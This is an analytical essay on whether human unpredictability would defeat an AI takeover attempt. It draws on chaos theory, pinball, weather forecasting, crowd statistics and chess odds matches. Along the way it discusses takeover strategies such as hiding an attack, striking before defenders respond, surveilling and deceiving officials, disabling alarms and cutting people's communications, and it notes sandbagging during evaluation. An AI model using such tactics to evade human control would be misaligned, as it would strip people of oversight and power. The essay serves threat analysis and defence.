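# Would Human Unpredictability Defeat an AI Takeover Attempt?

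## The argument from unpredictability and the reply to it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. A takeover attempt is any action by AI systems towards that end, whether or not it works. Most writing on the subject concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. The defenders would be governments, companies, individuals and the AI systems that still work for them. Researchers disagree about how likely an attempt is and how it would end. Part of that disagreement is about prediction, because people are hard to predict and an AI seeking power would have to deal with many of them.

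Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for worrying in three steps before criticising it. First, developers have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals. Second, nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals its makers intend, and many goals are easier to achieve with more resources, which brings the system into conflict with people. Third, systems more capable than humans could take control, either quickly or by gathering power over time. Grace finds gaps in every step and concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds reasonable arguments that takeover is the default outcome unless people make concerted efforts to prevent it. Testing gives only partial protection, because a system's results may understate what it can do. The *International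 AI Safety Report 2026* says that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than they do elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging.

### The argument

People who argue from unpredictability can grant that a misaligned AI may one day exist and want power. Their point concerns the contest that would follow. In premises, it runs like this:

1. A takeover attempt succeeds only if the AI has a plan that survives the defenders' resistance.
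2. A plan survives resistance only if its maker can predict well what the defenders will do.
3. The defenders are too many, too varied and too inventive for anyone to predict well.

It follows that an attempt would probably fail. A stronger form of the argument adds one more premise:

4. A rational AI would know all this, and would not act on a plan it expected to fail.

On the stronger form, the attempt never happens.

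Andy Southgate, who has a doctorate in physics and a background in cybersecurity, briefly states the strong form of the argument on his personal web page, Southgate AI. The page is playful in tone and partly addressed to future superintelligences (AIs that far exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task). His "Southgate Conjecture", which he dates to 2021, starts from the claim that a synthetic agent "cannot form a complete model of the human experience". Southgate infers that such an agent cannot reliably predict the results of its actions where people are involved, and so has no rational basis for annihilating humanity, since people might turn out to be essential to its own goals.

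Neither inference is secure. A baker can predict roughly how many loaves to bake without a complete model of any customer. And if an AI cannot tell what would follow from killing people, it also cannot tell what would follow from leaving them free, since free people may switch it off. An AI that took Southgate's worry seriously might keep people alive and under guard. That would be disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people survive. So even if the conjecture is true, it is a reason to doubt extinction but not takeover. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay by another writer, has the same limit. It concludes only that a superintelligence would preserve people because no simulation could replace them, and it assumes an AI that wants to maximise its knowledge. Southgate does not rely on the conjecture alone, and urges people to start building defences before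 any AI can attack.

Premise 3 has better support than this, from research on a different problem. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) ask why AI systems that do well in testing can go wrong once people, institutions and other AI systems react to them. They give three reasons why a system cannot fully predict these reactions. First, a capable AI working at scale creates new situations, so no past data show how people behave in them. Second, people who know that a system is predicting them may change their behaviour in response. Third, the possible combinations of everyone's actions multiply too fast for any computation to cover. They also describe an effect they call self-undermining, in which people have more reason to abandon a pattern of behaviour the harder a system exploits it. If an AI had studied how governments respond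 to ordinary cyberattacks, what it had learned would become less reliable as soon as those governments understood what they were facing.

But adaptation takes time. Trivedi and colleagues themselves observe that people and institutions change over weeks, months or years, while developers can alter an AI system in days. Premise 3 is much stronger if the struggle lasts a year than if it lasts an afternoon.

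### The reply

The central claim on the other side is that an attacker can win without knowing what its opponents will do. It breaks down into separate replies, each of which denies a particular premise:

1. A plan can work against most of the responses open to the defenders, whichever they choose. This denies premise 2.
2. A plan can be adaptive: the attacker corrects it as events unfold and so does not need to forecast them. This also denies premise 2.
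3. An attack can prevent a response, by staying hidden or by finishing before anyone acts. There is then no resistance to survive, which denies premise 1.
4. The defenders' responses differ in detail but fall into a few familiar kinds, and knowing the kinds may be enough. This denies premise 3.
5. An AI may gamble on poor odds if waiting looks worse. This denies premise 4.

One objection to premise 2 is that the same reasoning would imply that people cannot carry out plans in an unpredictable world, which they do all the time. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes this objection to arguments from chaos theory. A defender of premise 2 can answer that people already exploit most of the world's regularities, leaving little for a cleverer planner to find. According to the essay, there is no principled reason to believe this. Grace takes the idea more seriously, describing a world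 in which schemes only slightly more complicated than today's are feasible before uncertainty swamps them. But Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to exceed human performance, and lists contests among the most likely places for it, because what matters in a contest is being better than the opponent.

Premise 2 is plainly right for one sort of plan. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts a story told among people who worry about AI. A confined system says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this sets off a series of events that no human could understand and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who wrote the page for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, think no intelligence could carry out such a plan, because at some point it would depend on something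 nobody can forecast. They add that the story is "not a crux for many people". A reader commenting on their essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explained why. A capable system asked to solve a problem, the reader wrote, would look for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". A system planning for itself would presumably do the same.

A little notation shows when prediction matters and when it does not. Let w(p, r) be the chance that plan p wins if the defenders choose response r. An attacker who knew r in advance could pick the best plan against it. An attacker who knows only how likely each response is must settle on one plan for all of them. What the defenders gain from being unpredictable is the difference between the two:

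(average over r of the best w(p, r) for that r) − (the best average of w(p, r) that any single p achieves)

In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the opponent's next throw makes a large difference. A player who knows it always wins, and a player who doesn't wins a third of the time against random throws. But if an attacker has one plan that beats nearly every response, knowing the response in advance makes almost no difference, and unpredictability doesn't make people safer. Knowing the response also makes no difference when no plan beats any likely response, though in that case the defenders are protected by their strength rather than their unpredictability. An adaptive plan reduces the difference too, because the attacker sees part of the response before committing to the rest of the plan.

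Premise 2, then, amounts to assuming that takeover is a game like rock-paper-scissors. The reply shows that it need not be, but not that an AI would have a plan that would work against nearly anything humans did. Anyone who relies on the reply needs to explain what that plan might be.

Premise 1 raises the separate question of whether defenders will get a chance to respond at all. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast and to find where opposing arguments diverge. One pair they compared is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun argues partly from history that people develop countermeasures after each technological breakthrough,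 in a continuing back-and-forth. (A countermeasure here is anything defenders do to prevent, detect, stop or survive a takeover attempt.) Yampolskiy holds that existential risks allow no second chance. If he is right, people may be inventive enough to find a countermeasure but find it too late.

Across all the opposing pairs on existential risk, Koçak and colleagues traced 40.1% of the root disagreements to claims about causes, 25.7% to forecasts, and 19.0% to claims about present facts. The podcast guests they studied are not a representative sample, but the pattern fits this dispute well. Both sides agree that people are hard to predict, but they disagree about what follows from that when somebody plans against them. Past cases of such planning provide some evidence on this question.

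Trivedi and colleagues concede part of the reply to premise 3 when they describe the ways people and institutions adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". An attacker can expect somebody to try to shut down a data centre without knowing which official will give the order. Whether this general prediction is enough depends on the attack. An AI that copies itself to many data centres might survive any version of the shutdown order, whereas a plan to deceive one particular investigator could fail because of a detail the AI did not predict.

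Premise 4 is the weakest of the four. It assumes that an AI would judge its chances correctly and would have something to lose by trying, so it is about deterrence as much as prediction.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

Writers in this debate use "unpredictable" to mean different things, and the strength of the premises depends on which meaning a writer intends.

Unpredictability in principle is uncertainty that no amount of intelligence could remove, because physics or true randomness rules out the prediction. The usual examples come from chaos theory, which studies systems where tiny differences grow very fast. Unpredictability in practice comes from the attacker's limited information or ability, so a better-informed or more capable attacker could reduce it. For example, an AI may have little idea what a government will do in an emergency, but it would have a fair idea if it stole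 the government's emergency plan. Heninger and Johnson make the same distinction in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, separating uncertainty that better measurement or theory could reduce, extending reliable forecasts somewhat, from uncertainty that nothing could reduce.

Deliberate randomisation requires defenders to adopt a policy of choosing their defence by chance, so that an opponent can learn the odds but not the choice. Suppose a guard rolls a die each night to decide which of six doors to watch. A burglar who has studied the guard for years still cannot predict which door will be watched tonight, but knows that any given door is unwatched five nights in six and may accept those odds.

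Premise 3 is plausible mostly because people are unpredictable in practice. There are billions of them, they hold different beliefs, and no one has good data on how they would behave in a war with an AI. This kind of unpredictability diminishes as AI systems improve, so an argument built on it could hold for one generation of systems and fail for the next. Southgate's conjecture is about what an artificial agent can never do, so it needs unpredictability in principle, which does not diminish. But unpredictability in principle may concern things that do not decide the outcome, such as the exact words of an order that a general was always going to give. Defenders can randomise to create uncertainty about whatever the attacker most needs to know, but they must set the scheme up beforehand and keep the attacker from seeing or tampering with the source of randomness.

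### From takeover to extinction

To connect any of this with human survival, it helps to split the probability of extinction into four terms:

P(extinction) = P(a capable misaligned AI exists) × P(it attempts takeover) × P(the attempt succeeds) × P(extinction, given success)

Each term assumes that the events in the terms before it have happened, so multiplying them is valid even if the four events are not independent. The product covers only extinction through a successful takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against multiplying risk factors such as capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because the routes to catastrophe differ so much. For example, people may misuse a system that works as intended, or institutions may gradually hand over authority until they cannot take it back. The product leaves out those routes, as well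 as a failed takeover attempt that still kills everyone.

The first term depends on what developers build and how well they control its goals, not on how unpredictable defenders are. If premises 1 to 3 hold, the third term, the chance of success, is low. Premise 4 applies to the second term, the chance that the AI tries.

These middle terms are not independent. If people are hard to predict, an AI that attacks only when it expects to win will attack less often, but the attacks it does make will have better prospects, so the second term falls and the third may rise. An AI that overrates itself will make more attempts and succeed less often. Some of its failures could serve as warning shots, which are failed or limited attacks that alert people to the danger before a larger one. Either term alone can therefore mislead, so it is safer to argue about their product.

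Success in the third term means that the AI gains control, which humans could survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this point about cases where humans cannot regain control, which will not always lead to extinction and may instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate argument, since people live in scattered places and varied circumstances and some could adapt even after a global disaster. People's fate after a takeover would depend mainly on the AI's goals and the side effects of its projects. Unpredictability matters here only indirectly. An AI unsure whether it will need people has a reason to keep some of them, which is the sound part of Southgate's conjecture, and survivors who do unexpected things are harder to find. But an AI already in control has time to watch, wait and correct its mistakes,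 so surprise would help the survivors much less than it had helped the defenders.

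## A pinball table and the human brain: what no intelligence can predict

The best-developed case of unpredictability in principle is chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting conditions grow exponentially. The rules may be simple and involve no randomness. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that nobody ever knows the starting conditions exactly, and that in a chaotic system approximate knowledge of them doesn't give even an approximate forecast for long.

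A short formula gives the length of time. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at size e and grows by a factor g at each step. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D that matters, which takes n steps:

n = log(D / e) / log(g)

A more capable predictor can reduce e by measuring more finely. But the length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of e, so a huge improvement in measurement extends the forecast only a little.

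### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a simplified pinball table, flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine launching the ball twice in the same direction, along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference to 2d/R. The paths then spread apart over at least 5 cm before reaching the next disk, where the distance between them is at least:

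(2L / R) × d = (2 × 5 / 2) × d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Heninger starts with an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Since 5¹² is about 2.4 × 10⁸, the error after 12 bounces is about 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one path leads to the centre of the disk, the other misses it.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
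|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each row of the table is a thousand times more precise than the row above it, and each gains only about four bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision that physics allows, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum for the combined uncertainty in an object's position and velocity. This overstates the limit for a steel ball, because the minimum shrinks as mass grows. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle permits an error as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, which would be enough to predict about 22 bounces. The thermal motion of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably ruin the forecast sooner. The figure of 12 bounces is therefore less certain than Heninger suggests, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact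 number, since even precision ten million times finer than an atom would add only ten bounces.

Prediction limits are harder to establish for messier systems. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather forecasts at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, obtained some skill at 33 days for large-scale weather patterns. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the actual weather of 2020. This method can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. Some of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different model, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with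 62% in GraphCast. Even so, their result is a reason for caution about any claimed limit in a system as complicated as the atmosphere, and human behaviour is much less well understood.

### Neurons

The pinball example is relevant to AI takeover only if people are chaotic in some way that matters. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson review the evidence from single cells upwards. Some of the clearest evidence comes from small networks of connected guinea pig neurons, where uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so an error would grow a thousandfold in a tenth of a second or less. For the human brain as a whole, the clear case of chaos is an epileptic seizure, where uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity, recorded through the skull, is chaotic or just noisy. More recently,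 *Chaotic Dynamics and Effects of Cognitive State in Human Single Neurons* analysed recordings of over 1,800 neurons in a part of the brain involved in memory, made while people did a memory task, and found signs of chaos in many of them.

The same nervous tissue can also behave regularly. In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smell normally fires chaotically, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, the firing settles into a repeating pattern. Heninger and Johnson think chaotic and regular behaviour are both possible at every scale, from molecules to societies.

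They infer that where a brain is behaving chaotically, even the best physically possible copy of it would stop matching the original within about a second. The exact time depends on how accurate the copy is. At the rate measured in seizures, an error of one part in a million would double 20 times in six to ten seconds, enough to ruin the forecast. That is still much too short for planning a conversation or a takeover.

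An AI might try to manipulate a person by simulating them, testing thousands of sentences on the simulation, and then saying whichever one worked best. This method is impossible if people can't be simulated accurately, and AI Impacts suggests that the best model of a person may be a set of rules of thumb about how people tend to react. Completely controlling a brain would be even harder, because it would require a new input more than once a second, and some of the inputs would have to reach precise microscopic locations inside the skull.

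Heninger and Johnson add several caveats, because people are predictable in many ways. The parts of the brain behind a given behaviour may not be chaotic at the time. Where they are chaotic, the statistics may still be stable, so that a forecaster can predict how often people do something without knowing what a particular person will do. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also shift unpredictably, which makes even the odds hard to forecast. People also predict each other fairly well by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because their brains are alike. An AI lacks that advantage, but it can learn how people usually respond in another way if it is trained on a vast amount of human writing.

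It is unclear what this implies about persuasion. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how well the most capable human brainwashers do, but they had not done so. Several readers replied that people manipulate one another all the time without simulating anybody's neurons. A fraudster who phones a thousand people doesn't need to know which of them will pay. One reader still found some comfort in the theory, because if an AI has to keep correcting its influence on someone, a period without contact might be enough for that person to think clearly again.

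### From failed predictions to failed plans

Some things are impossible for any intelligence to predict, but this would defeat a takeover attempt only if every workable plan had to pass through a chaotic step, the details of that step mattered, and the attacker couldn't repair the damage afterwards. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this much. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson thought this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

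Heninger describes how professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. Heninger also wrote that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", and the main complaint in readers' comments on the post was that professionals do perform consistently well. One reader cited a claim that the best can play for days without losing a ball. In a discussion under *Applications of Chaos*, an essay on practical uses of chaos theory, a defender of Heninger replied that the post says only that nobody can predict the ball beyond 12 bounces, and that it describes how professionals cope. Both sides have a point. The calculation is about prediction, but Heninger's conclusion also mentions a limit on the player's abilities,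 and the calculation doesn't show where that limit is.

A player might also ignore the rules. Gwern's *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to get credit for a high score without playing well, such as steering the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine, paying a professional to play, or bribing the owner to edit the score table. The ball's chaotic path doesn't limit any of these. Similarly, an AI that couldn't predict how a security officer would respond to an alarm might disable the alarm. But several of Gwern's tricks depend on people, who are also unpredictable. The owner may refuse the bribe, or accept it and then tell someone.

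An AI could also make the world less chaotic. Engineers design roads to keep traffic flowing smoothly, and AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a similar reason to reduce the chaos around it. An AI that had already gained some power could make people easier to predict by cutting their communications or leaving them few choices. For this reason, the essay arguing that chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. To show that an AI must run into chaos, they would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems, without also ruling out the progress that people expect to make themselves, and nobody has produced such an argument.

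*Applications of Chaos* (2024), written with Hastings Greer, describes a more modest use for chaos theory. Knowing that a system is chaotic rules out many tools and solutions, which saves people from wasting time on them. Anyone judging takeover scenarios can therefore discard those that depend on impossible forecasts. An AI planning an attack could also use this knowledge to discard such plans.

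One reader drew a more hopeful lesson from the pinball calculation. No planner, however intelligent, can extract more from its data than the data contain, so to make something like a new virus it would need laboratories and many experiments. Defenders can restrict access to laboratories, and experiments take time. Another reader replied that an AI would only have to beat people, not physics. Both can be right. The same physical limits apply to people, so the limits give them no advantage over an AI, but they may slow an attack and so give defenders more chances to notice it.

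### Steering instead of forecasting

The pinball table also shows how much an adaptive plan can gain from constant correction. Suppose a machine could watch the ball and, at every bounce, nudge it to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and the machine would nudge the ball again. The ball would stay on course for as long as the machine kept working. Without these corrections, a ball that starts with a 0.1 mm error becomes unpredictable after three bounces.

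According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires the controller to be able to act on whatever is causing the uncertainty faster than the errors grow. Chaos can even help, for two reasons given in lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2015). A chaotic system eventually passes close to almost every state within its range, so a controller can wait for the one it wants. Small differences also grow, so a small push at the right moment has a large effect. Some systems need hardly any intelligence to control. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically when left alone, but fast vibration can hold it upright.

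The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones, though Gwern notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that this wording is the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase. Prediction and control can partly substitute for each other. A controller that reacts quickly can manage with crude forecasts and gentle pushes, while a slow one needs better forecasts or more force.

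Defenders would try to escape, which a pinball doesn't do, so a moth fleeing a bat is a closer comparison. When a moth hears a bat, the neurons controlling its flight fire more erratically as the bat approaches, according to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, and the moth darts about unpredictably. The bat can't know the path in advance, but bats still catch plenty of moths by following the echoes and adjusting as they fly.

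To steer people in this way, an AI would need to see what they were doing and respond in time. Suppose a minister it was deceiving began to have doubts. If the AI could read the minister's messages, it might notice within minutes and invent a reassuring explanation. If the minister raised those doubts with colleagues in a room without any devices, the AI might not learn of them until the police arrived. An adaptive plan therefore does not need foresight, but it does need surveillance and access. Defenders can take both away, but only if they know, or at least suspect, that somebody is steering them.

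### Crowds

Individual unpredictability can matter less when a plan depends on large numbers of people, because averages are steadier than individuals. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 30% chance of obeying a false evacuation order, and each decides independently. Nobody can say what a particular person will do, but the number who obey will almost certainly be between 2,850 and 3,150. An AI whose plan only required jammed roads could rely on roughly that many people obeying.

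The weak point is the assumption that people decide independently, since they copy each other and hear the same news. If the correlation between any two people's decisions is only 0.1, the share who obey typically differs from the forecast by about 14 percentage points, and adding more people barely reduces that error. Many important decisions are also made by a handful of officials, too few for their individual differences to average out.

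Weather models show both the strength and the weakness of forecasting averages. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, that advance the forecast by different amounts at each step. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. In a simpler simulated system, models trained only on the slow, large-scale variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models trained on everything. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that errors grow fastest in the small, fast motions they left out. A model trained without those motions can still learn their average effect on the weather. By analogy, an AI forecasting how a government will behave might do better by ignoring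 its officials' passing moods than by trying to simulate them.

But AI weather models do badly on extremes unlike anything in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing detail may be part of the reason. An open attempt by an AI to seize power would also be unlike anything in its data on human behaviour. Forecasts of ordinary behaviour would therefore help an attacker most before people realised that anything unusual was happening.

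### Long chains and short ones

Physics does rule out long, exact chains of manipulation, such as the one that begins with a change in a keeper's tone of voice. The attacker can't intervene in such a chain when chaos disrupts a step. Even without chaos, a longer chain is more likely to fail. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 12% chance of working (0.9²⁰).

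Physics doesn't rule out plans that are shorter or that allow for correction. If the attacker in this example can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the whole plan works about 82% of the time, even though the attacker is no better at predicting anything.

That figure assumes that a failed step carries no penalty. In practice, a failure might alert someone. If half of the failures exposed the attacker and ended the attempt, the chance of success would fall to about 32%, even though the defenders would be no harder to predict.

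## Chess and Go: predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The best-known reply to the argument from unpredictability comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't predict its moves, because that would require playing chess at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, it likewise becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals, even though its actions become harder to predict.

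This reply is about people predicting an AI, while Premise 2 says that an AI's plan can survive only if the AI predicts the human defenders well. Chess is relevant to that premise too, because Stockfish can't reliably predict its opponent's moves either.

### Planning for every reply

A chess program, or engine, considers a move it could make, then the replies that the rules allow, then its own answers to each reply, and so on. When it has looked as far ahead as time permits, it estimates which side is better off. It judges each of its possible moves by the most damaging reply, and plays the move that comes out best. If w(p, r) is again the chance that plan p wins against response r, the engine is looking for the plan with the best guaranteed result:

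max over p of (min over r of w(p, r))

This formula doesn't include a prediction of the opponent's moves. If a knight safely attacks the king and queen at once, the opponent has to move the king and will lose the queen, whichever square the king moves to.

In practice, engines save time by skipping many of the replies. One of the developers of Komodo, another strong engine, explained how in a 2020 forum thread, *Dragon versus Nakamura*. As soon as an ordinary search finds one reply that refutes a move, it ignores the other replies to that move, even if a human would be unlikely to find the refutation. Premise 2 is therefore false for chess, at least when the two sides start equal.

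### What a rating can predict

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from past results. The difference between two ratings gives a player's expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, Stockfish has a rating of 3700, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The gap is 818 points, so Carlsen's expected score at his peak would be:

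1 / (1 + 10^(818 / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 110.9) ≈ 0.009

That is about 0.9%, or one point in 112 games, almost certainly from two draws. The figure is rough because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

The same essay describes positions that Stockfish misjudges badly. In one, White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human can see at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. Such errors hardly affect its results. An AI could likewise be worse than people at some tasks and still beat them in a struggle for control.

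But the formula works only because both players have long records at the same game. No AI has a record of taking over the world, so nobody can calculate a rating for one. Yudkowsky and Soares's example shows that someone can be confident of the result while knowing nothing about the moves. Whether people should be that confident about an AI takeover depends on how large the AI's advantage would be and what it would have to overcome, which the example doesn't address.

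### Starting with fewer pieces

An AI that attempted takeover early on would probably have far fewer resources than the defenders, who own the power stations, the armies and most of the data centres. Chess has an old method for studying such unequal contests, called giving "odds", in which the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the game. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

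A small handicap barely helps even the best humans against a chess engine. In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, with a different handicap in each. ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reports that Nakamura drew the two games in which Komodo started without a pawn. He also drew the third, in which Komodo lacked a rook and he lacked only a knight. In the fourth he had no extra material but got several free moves at the start, and he lost. Komodo Dragon, a later version, gave Nakamura two pawns in 2020 and won 6.5 to 1.5. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop Komodo, thinks this score overstated the engine's advantage. In *GM Lenderman vs Dragon, two pawns and move Rapid* (2022), he wrote that Nakamura had been paying too much attention to the online chat, though Kaufman would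 still expect Dragon to win a rematch.

A knight made much more difference. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, which started each one without a knight. Smerdon notes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that the 900-point rating gap between them would normally give Komodo an expected score of 99.5%. Three-quarters of the people surveyed before the match predicted a resounding win for the engine, but Smerdon won 5–1. So the winner can be hard to predict, even for people who know the game well, when one side has much more skill and the other has more material.

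Weak players can also beat an engine if their head start is large enough. An amateur rated about 1100 played ten games against Stockfish without its queen and won nine. When Stockfish was missing two bishops instead, the amateur won about half the games. When it was missing a rook, the amateur took about 50 games to win once. A rook is nominally worth one point less than two bishops, but the amateur's extra rook started in the corner and usually came into play late, after Stockfish had won back most of the material. Similarly, an army that takes a week to mobilise may help little against an attack that lasts a day.

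Engines have since become much better at playing at a material disadvantage. Several independent programmers have made versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match in which one of these versions started each game without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14 of the 18 games and lost two. Komodo Dragon had won only three of its 21 games against grandmasters at the same odds, and lost ten.

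Later matches tested larger handicaps. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's results at knight and rook odds. He also drew a match at queen odds, played at an even faster speed. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a November 2025 event where players from club level up to international master had an extra rook and plenty of time to think. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the most recent results, from a prize challenge in March 2026 in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents without only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds offered, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, finished with a positive score.

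| Missing from the engine's side | Engine | Opponent | Human's thinking time | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Komodo, 2020 | Smerdon | Rapid | 1 out of 6 (17%) |
| Knight | Leela, 2024 | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 (83%) |
| Knight | Leela, by mid-2025 | Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | Leela, 2025 | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 (68%) |
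| Rook | Leela, 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 out of 31 (71%) |
| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Leela, 2026 | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 out of 34 (41%) |

For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine. Masters haven't become any worse at chess, but machines have improved enough that this is no longer a safe assumption. If the same is true of takeover attempts, an advantage in resources that protects people from one generation of AI may not protect them from the next.

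Thinking time matters about as much as material. Players compare events by using the Elo formula backwards to find the rating that would explain a given score. Playing without a rook in Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In three-minute games against some of the world's best players, also without a rook, its results correspond to a rating of 2909. Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference of about 600 points to how much better people play when they have time to think. At slow speeds, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin has narrowly beaten Leela when given an extra knight, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. An AI would therefore gain a lot by forcing defenders to decide quickly, so anything that slowed the contest down would help them a lot.

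### When the attacker is behind, it needs mistakes

Odds games also show a limit to the claim that an engine wins without predicting its opponent. An engine that starts without its queen is in a lost position, so the opponent has a reply to every move that keeps it lost. The guaranteed result in the formula above is therefore a loss for every move, and the formula can't be used to choose between them. To have any chance, the engine must choose moves that are likely to lead the opponent into mistakes, which requires some idea of how opponents behave.

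According to *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, the special versions of Leela do this by avoiding exchanges of pieces, even when this makes their position objectively worse, and by steering the game into pawn formations that people have little experience of. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish such moves, but humans often don't. Kaufman thinks avoiding exchanges is the right policy against other engines too, since trailing by 8 points of material to 9 is less serious than trailing by 4 to 5. Some of Leela's success may therefore have little to do with human psychology.

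An attacker that starts far behind therefore needs to predict its opponents, which supports premise 2. But a crude prediction is enough. Leela's methods rely on people making mistakes in crowded, unfamiliar positions, and don't require predicting which mistake a particular person will make or when.

Smerdon beat Leela by making the game dull, not by being unpredictable. He exchanged pieces whenever he could, sometimes giving up a pawn to do so, and chose an opening that blocks the centre of the board and leaves few tactical possibilities. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an extra rook unless their accuracy was at least 97%, on a measure that compares a player's moves with an engine's. Varied and surprising replies would mostly have been bad ones. If takeover is similar, defenders should keep things simple and avoid errors, for example by running essential services on systems that people can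 understand and operate by hand.

Nobody knows how large a handicap, in chess terms, an AI would have. If it depended on people to keep its computers running, it might be much worse off than an engine playing without a queen. But it might also persuade some of the people opposing it to change sides, an advantage that has no equivalent in chess.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

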